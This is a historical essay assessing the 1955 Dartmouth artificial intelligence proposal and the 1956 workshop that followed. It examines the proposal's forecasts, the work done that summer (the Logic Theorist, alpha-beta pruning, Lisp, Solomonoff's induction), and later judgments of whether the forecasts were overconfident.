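# The optimism of the 1955 Dartmouth AI proposal, judged in hindsight and at the AI@50 conference

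## What the 1955 proposal claimed

The Dartmouth proposal, a seventeen-page typescript dated 31 August 1955, is a request by four American researchers for the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study of "artificial intelligence". They wanted about ten people to spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, looking for ways to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The workshop went ahead, and most histories count it as the start of artificial intelligence (AI) as a field of research. In July 2006 five of the participants returned to Dartmouth for an anniversary conference, AI@50, to judge what had come of it.

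*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, is more carefully worded than many retellings of it. The proposal is also known as the first in a long line of overconfident forecasts about thinking machines, and whether it deserves that reputation depends on its wording.

### The authors and the name

A computer in 1955 was a room-sized machine for long mathematical calculations that had until then needed skilled people, and the four authors sometimes called it an "automatic calculator". The IBM 701, one of the leading models, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes, according to Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Programming was slow because Fortran, which would let programmers write something close to ordinary algebra, was not yet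 running. A few people had tried uses other than calculation. At IBM, Arthur Samuel was writing a program that played checkers.

Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded the statistical theory of information. He had proposed a chess program in 1950 and built small machines out of relays, including a mouse that searched a maze. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a learning machine from artificial nerve cells as an undergraduate. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped design its 701 computer. John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, took the lead in writing the proposal, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024). His doctorate was on differential equations, and in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) he dated his first real programming to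 1955.

They already knew one another. McCarthy and Minsky had been graduate students together at Princeton and had spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell. Rochester came to Dartmouth about a computer that IBM was going to share among New England colleges, met McCarthy, and invited him to IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie for the summer of 1955. The idea of a summer study was McCarthy's. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987), he traced it to a RAND Corporation summer study on some defence topic that people thought had gone well.

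The term "artificial intelligence" came out of McCarthy's disappointment with an earlier book. Since 1952 he and Shannon had been collecting papers for *Automata Studies*. Automata are idealised machines that pass from one state to another by fixed rules, and McCarthy had hoped that contributors would write about machines that behave intelligently. Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any mention of machine intelligence, and most contributors then wrote about automata. McCarthy found many of the papers "pedestrian", though he later granted that he had no right to complain about a volume that included a famous paper by the logician Stephen Kleene. For the summer study he wanted a title that nobody could misread. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a note of October 2006, he said that he chose the term "to nail the flag to the mast" and to fix the participants' attention on the subject.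 He vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before but never found where.

In a book review that *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reproduces, McCarthy wrote that he also wanted to get away from "cybernetics", the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He thought its stress on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

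### Three claims

The proposal's opening paragraph contains two claims, and a third appears under the first of its numbered problems. Retellings tend to merge the three, although quite different evidence would disprove each one.

The study's working assumption was a conjecture about "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The four supposed that one could, in principle, describe each of these precisely enough for someone to build a machine that simulates it. The conjecture sets no date, and failed projects do not refute it, since the next attempt at a description might succeed. Refuting it would require showing that some feature of intelligence can never be described precisely enough, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without a proof. The wording raises another difficulty because it ties simulation to description. If a machine learned an intelligent skill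 from examples and nobody could say how it performed the skill, it would be simulating something nobody had described. That would support the conjecture only if a precise account of the learning procedure is enough.

The four did not define intelligence either. McCarthy wrote the definition often quoted with the proposal, about making machines act in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", at the top of a mailing list he sent round after the workshop. Some copies of the proposal print that list as their last pages, and the National Academy of Sciences memoir quotes the sentence as if it were part of the August 1955 text.

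The summer forecast does have a date. The four thought that "a carefully selected group of scientists", working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" in "one or more of these problems". Armstrong and colleagues class this as a plan, meaning a prediction that a certain result will follow if someone does certain things. A significant advance on one problem would be enough to make the forecast true. It would be false only if a selected group spent the summer working together and made no significant advance on any of the problems. If the group never forms, or its members come and go and keep to their own projects, the forecast is untested rather than false.

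The programming claim starts from the premise that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a general-purpose computer imitate that machine. AI therefore needed no special hardware, only enough speed, enough memory and the right program. The four allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions. But the major obstacle, they wrote, was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines they had. A later program that was small enough for an IBM 701 but did far more than anyone in 1955 could make a 701 do would be strong evidence for the claim. The claim would fail if the programs that finally worked could not have run on anything like a 701, so that progress had to wait for bigger machines. Because "major" is comparative, a mixed record would leave room for argument.

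### The seven problems

After its opening paragraph, the proposal listed seven aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem". For several of them, it also described how much progress anyone had made.

1. Automatic computers. This entry contains the programming claim and cites no earlier work.
2. Programming a computer to use a language. Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture. To generalise would then be to admit a new word, with rules for what sentences containing it imply. Nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples.
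3. "Neuron nets", now called neural networks: systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting their connections. The question was how to arrange such units so that they form concepts. The four named about ten researchers or groups, themselves included, and reported "partial results" and a need for more theory.
4. The size of a calculation. A machine that can check answers can solve a problem by trying every possible answer in turn, but that is inefficient, and to say how inefficient one needs a measure of how complex a calculation is. Shannon and McCarthy had some partial results.
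5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably work on improving itself. There were "some schemes" for this, which the four thought worth further study.
6. Abstractions. One can define some kinds of abstraction clearly and others less so. The four suggested classifying them and finding ways for a machine to form them from sensory data.
7. Randomness and creativity. Perhaps creative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness, with intuition to guide it.

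The four proposers were outlining a research programme, and they distinguished their hunches from results. They reported no solved problems and hedged often. They introduced their theory of language with "it may be speculated", called their idea about creativity a "clearly incomplete conjecture", and said of abstraction only that a direct attempt "would seem worthwhile".

### The plan, the money and the four research statements

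The organisers would send the proposal to possible participants, ask what each would like to work on, and invite those who seemed likely to contribute most. Members would circulate their earlier work and their ideas in the months beforehand. During the summer there would be regular research seminars, with time to work alone or "in informal small groups". Nobody was assigned to divide the seven problems among the members, and the four organisers promised the foundation no particular product.

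They asked for $13,500, as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six faculty salaries of $1,200 | $7,200 |
| Two graduate students at $700 | $1,400 |
| Travel and rent for eight people, averaging $300 | $2,400 |
| Secretary, duplicating and organisation | $850 |
| Additional travel | $600 |
| Contingencies | $550 |
| Total as stated | $13,500 |

The budget covered eight salaries, and Bell and IBM were to pay Shannon and Rochester, which makes ten participants. The proposal gives the total as $13,500, as does the Rockefeller Archive Center. But the items add up to $13,000, so either the original sum or a later copy of it is off by $500. In 1987 McCarthy wrongly recalled asking for $15,000. The foundation granted much less than the $13,500 requested.

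McCarthy and colleagues attached statements in which each author described the work he planned to do. Shannon offered two topics. The first was to apply information theory to computers and brain models, for instance to the problem of computing reliably with unreliable parts. The second was to design simple artificial environments and model brains that could adapt to them, then gradually make both more complex. He remarked that people who discuss mechanised intelligence usually think of its most advanced feats, such as proving theorems or playing chess, and he proposed to start with simpler tasks. He also warned that he might not be able to stay for the full two months "because of personal considerations".

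Minsky wrote about machines that learn by trial and error. Such a machine makes only "painfully slow" progress, he argued, unless it can form abstractions, both of what it senses and of what its own actions change. If the two kinds fitted together properly, the machine would build up an internal model of its surroundings and could try out solutions there before acting. He hoped by the summer of 1956 to have a design "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer". (Judith Hertog, writing in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, credits this hope to McCarthy.)

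Rochester's subject was originality. A programmer normally gives a computer a rule for every contingency, and Rochester wanted to know how a machine could handle situations its rules didn't cover. He borrowed from the psychologist Kenneth Craik the idea that the brain builds small working models of the world and uses them to predict. Rochester suspected that when a model fails, well-directed randomness is needed to vary it. One could try to copy how the brain does this, or pick a class of real problems and write programs for them. His simulations of neuron nets had not yet yielded a way to solve problems that need originality, and he planned to try writing the programs next.

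McCarthy proposed to study language. He doubted that applying trial and error directly to sensations and movements would ever produce complicated behaviour, and thought that people produce it by working at a higher level, forming conjectures in words. He therefore hoped to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress, as English speakers can, and in which arguments that are short in English would also be short.

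The four statements overlap. Shannon, Minsky and Rochester were all thinking about how a brain or machine comes to fit its environment, and McCarthy agreed with Minsky that trial and error needs abstraction. But the summer forecast depended on people working together, and none of the four men described a task that he would share with another, and one of them might leave early.

### Did they expect to solve AI in a summer?

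The four proposers forecast an advance on at least one problem, which is much less than solving it. A common version of the story credits them with a far larger claim. Peter (2024), in *AI was born at a US summer camp 68 years ago*, writes that the scientists at Dartmouth were convinced they could "solve the problem of machine intelligence in a single summer". Nothing in the proposal supports this. The plainest evidence is Rochester's statement, which shows that he did not expect to finish that summer. He thought that either of his two routes to machine originality would probably succeed in the end, but he could not tell which was faster, or "how many years or generations" the work might need.

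The story has some basis in the proposal's aims and in McCarthy's later recollections. The proposal described an attempt to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and a hasty reader could mistake these aims for promises. McCarthy also seems to have hoped for more than the proposal stated. In 2006 he wrote that he had hoped for "a breakthrough towards human-level AI" at Dartmouth, and a year later he told the Computer History Museum that his belief in "substantial progress in a summer" had been "very much over optimistic". These are one man's memories from half a century later, and even the breakthrough he recalled hoping for would have been a step towards human-level AI rather than its achievement.

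The four's forecast is hard to mark right or wrong because they never said what a "significant advance" would be. It might have meant a running program, a theorem, or only an idea that somebody took home and made work two years later. They named no one to judge it and did not say whether a program mostly written before the workshop would count. It is also unclear what "these problems" refers to, since the phrase comes after the four broad aims (language, concepts, human problem-solving, self-improvement) but before the seven numbered problems. A good theorem on the size of calculations would be an advance on one of the seven problems but arguably on none of the four aims.

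This looseness lets later readers judge the forecast almost as they please. Armstrong and colleagues found no great overconfidence in the full text, yet they judged its predictions "very wrong", arguing that the tasks were much harder than the proposal claimed and that nobody had completed them even by 2014. That judgment would be fair if the proposal had predicted that the tasks would be completed, but it did not. A lenient reader could count any useful idea that someone had in Hanover that summer as a success. A colleague could at least have checked Minsky's hope of having a design nearly ready to program by a given summer.

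## What happened at the 1956 workshop and what came out of it

Minsky seems to have missed his target. On 7 August 1956, in the eighth week of the workshop, Rochester said that he liked Minsky's ideas but that they were not yet concrete enough to start on. The remark survives because Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher from the New York firm Technical Research Group, took notes on much of what he heard that summer.

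His widow, Grace Solomonoff, used those notebooks to write the fullest account of the workshop, *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. She also had the notes of Trenchard More. Rochester was busy with IBM's new 704 computer and sent More in his place for three weeks. She admits that her account is a "Ray's eye view". McCarthy gave his recollections decades later and warned that he remembered well only what touched his own interests, so the notes are better evidence for dates and attendance.

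### Half the money and a changing cast

In November 1955 Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation offered McCarthy $7,500 for five weeks, about 56 per cent of the $13,500 requested. Morison called it a "modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. McCarthy later recalled requesting $15,000, and Hertog gives the request as $14,000. McCarthy remembered the size of the grant correctly, and he doubted that the group spent all of it.

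Accounts differ on how long the workshop lasted. The Archive Center describes a five-week gathering, which is what the foundation offered to pay for. Many histories give six weeks. Ray Solomonoff wrote "roughly eight weeks, from about June 18 to August 17", and Minsky and More agreed with him. Those dates span almost nine weeks. Solomonoff gave a talk on the last day, so the shorter figures are hard to defend.

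In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven planned attendees. Six were to stay for the whole period, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff did. Two of the other three, Donald MacKay and John Holland, never came. McCarthy lost his list of who attended. According to Solomonoff's list, about twenty people came at some point, many of them for a day or less. More's list has 32 names, but it mixes people who came with people he thought should have come.

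Even the three who stayed did not attend every session. Trenchard More took the roll in the fifth and sixth weeks. In the fifth week, the same four people came every day: McCarthy, Solomonoff, More and Tom Etter. Minsky was not among them. In the sixth week, attendance ranged from seven on Tuesday to three on Friday, when both Minsky and Solomonoff were away. Over the whole summer, between three and about eight people attended each daily session.

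They met on the top floor of the mathematics department, where one of them usually led a discussion of his own work. On 23 July the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electrical machine that rewired its own inputs until it reached a stable state. Solomonoff noted that it had no memory of earlier solutions, so if it learned to handle one situation and then a second, going back to the first took as long as before. Trenchard More noted that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of its units. According to Solomonoff's notes on that session, McCarthy thought speeding up search was the only real problem.

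The group never found a common project. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy asked the others about working on chess, perhaps using an IBM 704. Minsky was "very much against" it and wanted more interest in his own work on geometry. Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with the artificial intelligence problem, and Samuel thought checkers would work just as well. Rochester and Selfridge would have gone along with it without much enthusiasm.

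Nobody wrote a final report on the workshop. In March, Minsky had recommended Solomonoff to the other organisers partly because Solomonoff's notebooks might provide most of one "automatically". The closest thing to a report is More's *Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1956), a memorandum issued by IBM on the fifth and sixth weeks. McCarthy summarised the summer at a symposium on information theory in September but missed the deadline for the printed proceedings.

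### What Newell, Simon and Samuel brought

The most impressive work at Dartmouth came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had developed the Logic Theorist with the programmer Cliff Shaw. The program searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon had planned to stay at the workshop for two weeks but came for a few days.

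The Logic Theorist searched for a proof by working backwards from the theorem. Working forwards, by deriving everything that follows from the axioms until the theorem turns up, is hopeless for all but the shortest proofs because the number of consequences grows so quickly. The program first checked whether it could get the theorem from an axiom or something already proved just by substituting for the variables. If not, it looked for a known statement of the form "if X, then the theorem" and made X its new goal. For a theorem of the form "if A then C", it could also take a known statement "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C". It treated each subgoal the same way until it reached something known or gave up.

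Suppose the goal is to prove "p or not-p". One axiom of *Principia* is "if (a or b), then (b or a)". If a is replaced with not-p and b with p, the second half of the axiom becomes the goal, and the first half, "not-p or p", becomes the subgoal. In *Principia*, that is another way of writing "if p then p", a theorem already proved in the book, so the search is over.

Many subgoals lead nowhere, so the program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but can miss a proof that exists. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia* and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

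The program's design did not come from the workshop, since Newell and Simon's report on it, *The Logic Theory Machine*, is dated 15 June 1956, a few days before the first participants arrived. The count of 38 theorems proved may be later, because the report specified the program rather than its implementation on a computer, and the team's study of its performance, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, did not appear until February 1957. Still, McCarthy remembered that by the summer of 1956 only Newell, Simon and Shaw, and Samuel with his work on learning in checkers, had results from a running program.

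McCarthy called Newell and Simon "the stars of the show". They compared the program's output with records of students who had worked on similar problems. The students had moved symbols around according to rules, without being told what the symbols meant. Newell and Simon also described IPL, the list-processing language they had used to write the program. Minsky was less impressed. He later explained that he had sketched a search procedure for a geometry machine and simulated it by hand in about an hour.

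### Two ways to search less

Minsky led a discussion on 13 August of a machine for proving theorems in geometry. A program that works backwards from a theorem runs into the same difficulty as the Logic Theorist, because most of the subgoals it generates are useless and many are false and therefore unprovable. Minsky proposed giving the machine a diagram and letting it attempt only subgoals that were true in the diagram.

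For example, a machine could try to prove two angles equal by showing that they are corresponding angles on parallel lines, or that they are matching angles of congruent triangles. If the lines clearly meet in the diagram, it can drop the first approach, along with everything it would have tried in order to prove the lines parallel. The machine still has to prove any subgoal that holds in the diagram, because it may hold by accident, for instance if someone drew an equilateral triangle for a theorem about all isosceles triangles.

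McCarthy's contribution came from computer chess. Alex Bernstein of IBM, who was designing a chess program, spoke on 8 August. Such a program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. This procedure is called minimax. McCarthy recalled that he responded by inventing what became alpha-beta pruning and recommending it to Bernstein, who was unconvinced.

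Suppose the program has two possible moves, A and B. It has examined every reply to A, and the worst scores 3, so A guarantees 3. It then finds that the opponent's first reply to B scores 2. The opponent can choose this reply, so B is worth 2 at most, whatever the other replies score. A is better, and the program doesn't need to examine B's remaining replies. If there are 29 of them, it avoids 29 evaluations, and deeper in the tree each one could have been the start of a long analysis.

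Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax in less time, as McCarthy said at a meeting in July 2006 (notes by Chao and Aggarwal, 2006, in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*). How much less depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. With 30 moves available at every turn, looking four turns ahead with minimax means scoring 810,000 positions. If the program examines the best move first each time, alpha-beta reduces that to 1,799.

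### What followed

Rochester took Minsky's geometry idea back to IBM and gave it to Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who had not been at Dartmouth. According to Stoyan's *Early LISP History (1956-1959)*, Gelernter joined the company in September 1956 and the project began early in 1957. By 1959 he had a working geometry prover. In 1987 McCarthy still considered it IBM's best work in AI.

That project needed a programming language, and the choice led to Lisp. Programs for numerical work usually kept their data in blocks of memory whose size the programmer fixed in advance. This works for a table of numbers but not for a proof search, where nobody knows beforehand how many subgoals there will be or how long the formulas will get. List processing stores each item with the address of the next, so a program can lengthen or rearrange a list by changing an address. The IBM 704 happened to suit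 this well because each 36-bit word of its memory had room for two 15-bit addresses, one for an item and one for the rest of the list.

McCarthy (1979) recalled in *History of Lisp* that he began to want a list-processing language at the workshop, when Newell and Simon described theirs, IPL. He liked its use of lists but not how closely it followed the instructions of one particular machine. Fortran, then nearly ready, would let programmers put one function inside another, as in algebra, and he wanted to handle lists the same way. Some people proposed moving IPL to the IBM 704 for the geometry project, but McCarthy, the project's consultant, persuaded IBM to extend Fortran instead. Gelernter and Carl Gerberich built the extension, called the Fortran List Processing Language.

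McCarthy reached the limits of the extended Fortran in the summer of 1958, when he tried to write a program for differentiating algebraic expressions. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the natural program splits the sum and applies itself to each part, but the language did not allow a function to call itself. It also lacked conditional expressions, which choose between formulas depending on the case. McCarthy had thought of these while programming chess moves. He decided he needed a new language and began implementing Lisp at MIT that autumn.

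Solomonoff spent the summer working on induction, or predicting new cases from old ones. He filled 175 pages and turned them into a paper, "An Inductive Inference Machine", about a machine that would learn from worked examples. McCarthy sent it to the Rockefeller Foundation in November, and Morison replied that he was pleased the seminar had got far enough for someone to work out some of the ideas "so fully".

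A conversation with McCarthy took the work further. Solomonoff had asked him how to extend a long sequence of symbols describing events in the world. The next day McCarthy asked him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that had printed exactly that sequence and was about to print the next symbol. Wouldn't he bet that the symbol would be correct? Solomonoff wrote at the time that the idea "may, indeed, work". In 1964 he published a general theory based on it. The theory gives every program that would print the sequence so far a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so a program three bits shorter than another counts eight times as much. The prediction for the next symbol depends on the total weight of the programs that would print it. The theory became a foundation of algorithmic information theory.

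In a piece for a memorial to his friend Solomonoff, Minsky wrote that Solomonoff's symbolic methods "completely replaced" his own work on getting neural networks to learn. But historians usually give Newell and Simon more of the credit for the field's turn towards symbols.

### Grading the summer forecast

Set against the proposal's seven problems, the results are uneven.

| Problem in the proposal | Work at the workshop or connected with it |
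|---|---|
| Automatic computers | IPL, brought by Newell and Simon; Lisp from 1958 |
| Using a language | McCarthy's ideas about logic, which he was not ready to present until 1958 |
| Neural networks | A paper by Rochester and others on simulated groups of nerve cells, presented in September |
| Size of a calculation | Alpha-beta pruning and Minsky's diagram test |
| Self-improvement | Samuel's learning program for checkers, begun earlier |
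| Abstractions | Solomonoff's paper on induction |
| Randomness and creativity | Discussion only |

Some of these entries are generous. The proposal called for a measure of how complex a calculation is, which a trick for shortening a search does not provide. The *Directory of Box A*, an index of Solomonoff's papers, does list a paper by McCarthy on the speed of Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Solomonoff's machine worked on symbols, not on the sensory data that the proposal mentioned. The Logic Theorist has no obvious place in the table. It fits the broader aim of solving problems "now reserved for humans", so whether it counts depends on which problems the forecast was about.

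The summer forecast came true easily if Newell and Simon's program counts as a significant advance and presenting it at Dartmouth was enough. But this is a poor test, because they had designed the program before they arrived, and it would have been just as significant if McCarthy had cancelled the workshop.

The proposal predicted what a group could do if its members worked together. McCarthy wrote that there was "no real joint work", so strictly the forecast remains untested. The best candidate for an exception is alpha-beta pruning, which McCarthy thought of that summer in response to Bernstein's program. But Bernstein didn't accept the idea or help develop it, and people at conferences often have good ideas during someone else's talk without working together.

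The forecast holds up better when judged by what followed, provided that an idea conceived in Hanover and completed elsewhere counts as an advance. The geometry prover, Lisp and Solomonoff's theory were all significant, though they took between two and eight years. It is less clear how much credit the workshop deserves. McCarthy could have learned about list processing without the workshop, when Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist at the symposium in September. It is harder to see how Rochester would have encountered Minsky's geometry idea so soon, or Solomonoff the idea of the computer in the old house, if they had not spent part of the summer in the same place. Summing up the summer in his notebook, Solomonoff wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive", and listed among its benefits that he now knew "how poor most thought in this field is".

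## Why the summer fell short and whether the forecast was too optimistic

McCarthy explained the summer's disappointments several times and did not always give the same main cause. In 1987 he stressed that the Rockefeller money came only in December 1955, when most of the people he wanted already had firm plans for the summer. He thought the foundation had acted fast by foundation standards, but wrote that in hindsight the organisers should have tried for 1957.

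In 2006 McCarthy gave two different main reasons why the summer fell short. In July, in *Dartmouth and Beyond*, his slides for a meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he said that AI presented many more difficulties than anyone knew of in 1956. In October he wrote that "the main reason" was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them".

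McCarthy's two explanations from 2006 may differ only by accident, since they share whole sentences. His slides list the halved grant, the separate agendas and the difficulty of AI. In the October version, he says there are three reasons but lists only the first two. He probably left out the third by mistake when he turned his slides into prose, and the words "main reason" ended up attached to the second.

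Nilsson (2010), in a history of the field, quotes McCarthy as telling the anniversary conference that "AI is harder than we thought". McCarthy had held something like this view for decades. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes him as saying in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first.

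### What each explanation means for the forecast

If the problem was money or timing, the group described in the summer forecast never assembled, and nobody can say what it would have done. Money is a weak explanation, because McCarthy himself doubted that the group spent the $7,500 it had. The late decision explains more, since it accounts for many of the absences and short visits. But McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff were in Hanover all summer, and they did not start a joint project either.

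The participants' separate agendas explain why the summer fell short. They also leave the forecast untested, because it was about what people could do by working together. The organisers share the blame for this, since they did not require anyone to collaborate. They had planned to ask each participant what he wanted to work on, and their own research statements described four separate projects.

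In 2006 McCarthy told the AAAI meeting that human-level AI was more likely to come from individuals doing basic research than from programmes that committees recommend, and that no committee had ever suggested a topic he worked on. He wanted some agency to give young researchers five-year fellowships and mostly leave them alone. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal, he thought one in twenty would make a breakthrough.

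If AI was harder than anyone knew, the organisers misjudged the subject itself. That would help explain why McCarthy's hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI failed, but it explains less about the written forecast, because a significant advance on one part of a problem can be possible in two months even if the whole problem is far harder than anyone suspects.

The following years were a better test of that hope. McCarthy and Minsky started an AI group at MIT in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted by Muehlhauser, says that McCarthy set up the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal that Moravec calls "then-plausible". Both groups worked on AI full time for years instead of weeks. They did not build a fully intelligent machine, so a bigger Rockefeller grant would hardly have produced one in 1956.

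### What the others remembered

The four other participants who returned to Dartmouth in July 2006 mostly talked about their own work, which fits McCarthy's point about agendas. Solomonoff said he went to the workshop hoping to convince everyone that machine learning was important, and came away knowing a lot about Turing machines. Minsky said he dropped neural networks, the subject of his doctorate, because he became convinced that other approaches using computers could make progress. Trenchard More said he had never liked either "artificial" or "intelligence" as a term for the field.

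Selfridge credited much of AI's growth to work outside the workshop. He mentioned Rochester's computer designs, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons (an early kind of neural network), and J. C. R. Licklider's part in time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once.

McCarthy also considered who was missing. Alan Turing, whom he considered the first to understand that programming computers was the main way to achieve AI, had died in 1954, and John von Neumann was already ill with cancer. McCarthy said that if some logicians had come, he might have hoped for their help with his half-formed ideas about reasoning in logic.

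### How far the workshop founded a field

In 1987 McCarthy called the summer's direct scientific results "meager", though perhaps no more so than those of many conferences. He thought the name "artificial intelligence" mattered more. When he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, Wiesner responded with enthusiasm rather than "a blank stare". This is only an anecdote, and Wiesner might have liked the idea under another name.

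McCarthy also remarked that the organisations that held out longest against the name "artificial intelligence" contributed little to the subject. Newell and Simon seem to be counterexamples. The historian Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Nilsson, reports that neither liked the name and that they called their work "complex information processing" for years. Samuel thought that "artificial" made the work sound phony.

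AI research had begun before Dartmouth. McCarthy himself dated the first continuous work on AI to Newell and Simon in 1954. That September, Newell heard Selfridge describe a program that learned to recognise letters, and immediately decided to study human thinking by simulating it. Simon celebrated 15 December 1955 as the birthday of heuristic problem solving by computer, because on that day he worked through the Logic Theorist's first proof by hand.

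Nilsson names three founding meetings, of which the Dartmouth workshop was the second. The first was a 1955 session on learning machines in Los Angeles, where Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley reported experiments with neural networks, Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen spoke on recognising patterns, and Newell presented a design for a chess program. The commentator, Walter Pitts, contrasted those who imitated the nervous system with Newell, who imitated the mind, but expected the two approaches to "come to the same thing in the end". The third meeting took place at Teddington in England in 1958, with papers by McCarthy, Minsky and Selfridge. At the 2006 AAAI meeting, the British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones pointed out that the usual story also omits the second conference on machine translation, held in 1956, the same year as the Dartmouth workshop.

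Cybernetics is the largest omission. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished archives to examine how the three were related. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Rockefeller Foundation had funded some of Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics in the 1940s, so McCarthy was asking for money from an early patron of the field he wanted to avoid.

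*Conjoined Twins*, a column on the history of computing in *Communications of the ACM*, describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support for work already partly under way, including work on neural networks. In the 1960s the leaders of AI drew firmer boundaries around the field and left out much of what they had inherited from cybernetics. The column refers to a citation study in which work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work until the early 1960s and much less prominent in the 1970s and 1980s.

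The workshop's reputation probably owes much to its participants' later work. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centres of AI research, and all four were among the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They also trained many of the people who later told the workshop's story. We can't know whether they would have built the same field without the workshop, but Newell and Simon had already begun their work before it.

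### Programs or machines

The four proposers thought the main obstacle was the lack of good programs, a claim that was open to dispute even in 1955. Willis Ware, who chaired the Los Angeles session, told the audience that computers would have to become many times faster, do many things at once, and have several orders of magnitude more memory.

Some of the early evidence favours the proposers. Before the Logic Theorist ran on a computer, Simon had his children act out the program, holding up cards that represented the contents of the machine's memory. Since people could carry out the program by hand, developing it did not depend on a faster machine. In a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, Minsky said that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two or three years earlier. The computer model had not changed, so better programs must have accounted for most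 of the improvement.

In chess, a good method can make up for a much slower computer. With 30 possible moves a turn, alpha-beta pruning can at best cut an eight-turn search from about 656 billion positions to 1.6 million. In that case, a programmer who did not know the method would need a machine about 405,000 times as fast to finish the search in the same time.

For the systems that now come closest to the proposal's aims, the arithmetic looks very different. An IBM 704 could do about 12,000 arithmetic operations a second. Take 10²⁶ operations as a round figure for training a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from text. The 704 would need

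10²⁶ ÷ 12,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10²¹ seconds,

or about 260 trillion years, some 19,000 times the age of the universe. Even a Samsung Galaxy S6, a 2015 phone that Muehlhauser gives as 2.9 million times faster than a 704, would need about 90 million years. If either round figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the conclusion stays the same.

The computers of the time were inadequate even if the proposers were thinking of running a finished program, which takes far less work than training a network. A small language model with a billion connection strengths needs roughly two operations per connection for each word it produces, so an IBM 704 with unlimited memory would take about 46 hours per word. At one byte per connection, the model would also need more than 100,000 times the memory of an IBM 701.

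So the programming claim fails for this kind of AI, unless there is an undiscovered and far more efficient way to learn a language. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected intelligence from an IBM 701 had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. They add that this assumption was not obviously right or wrong in 1955.

Better machines would not have been enough, however, because nobody in 1956 knew how to train a large network. A researcher with a modern data centre but only the methods of the time could have done little more than run programs like the Logic Theorist faster. If progress needed both hardware and methods, it is unclear what it would mean to call either one the major obstacle. The proposers were right that people were not yet making full use of their computers, but if they thought that doing so would achieve most of AI's goals, they were wrong.

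Shannon, one of the four, soon had doubts. At the same discussion in 1961, he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require "a different type of computer than any we have today". No single component would have an easily described job, because groups of components would perform each function together. That is a fair description of a neural network. Minsky was still willing to bet that a 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it.

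### The bolder predictions that came later

Much of the overconfidence attributed to the proposal actually appeared in later predictions. In a 1957 talk, published with Newell the next year, Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music of "considerable aesthetic value". He also said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but he dated this only to "a visible future".

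Unlike the summer forecast, the chess prediction had a deadline and an outcome that anyone could check. It was wrong by three decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as AAAI notes in its look back at the hopes of 1956.

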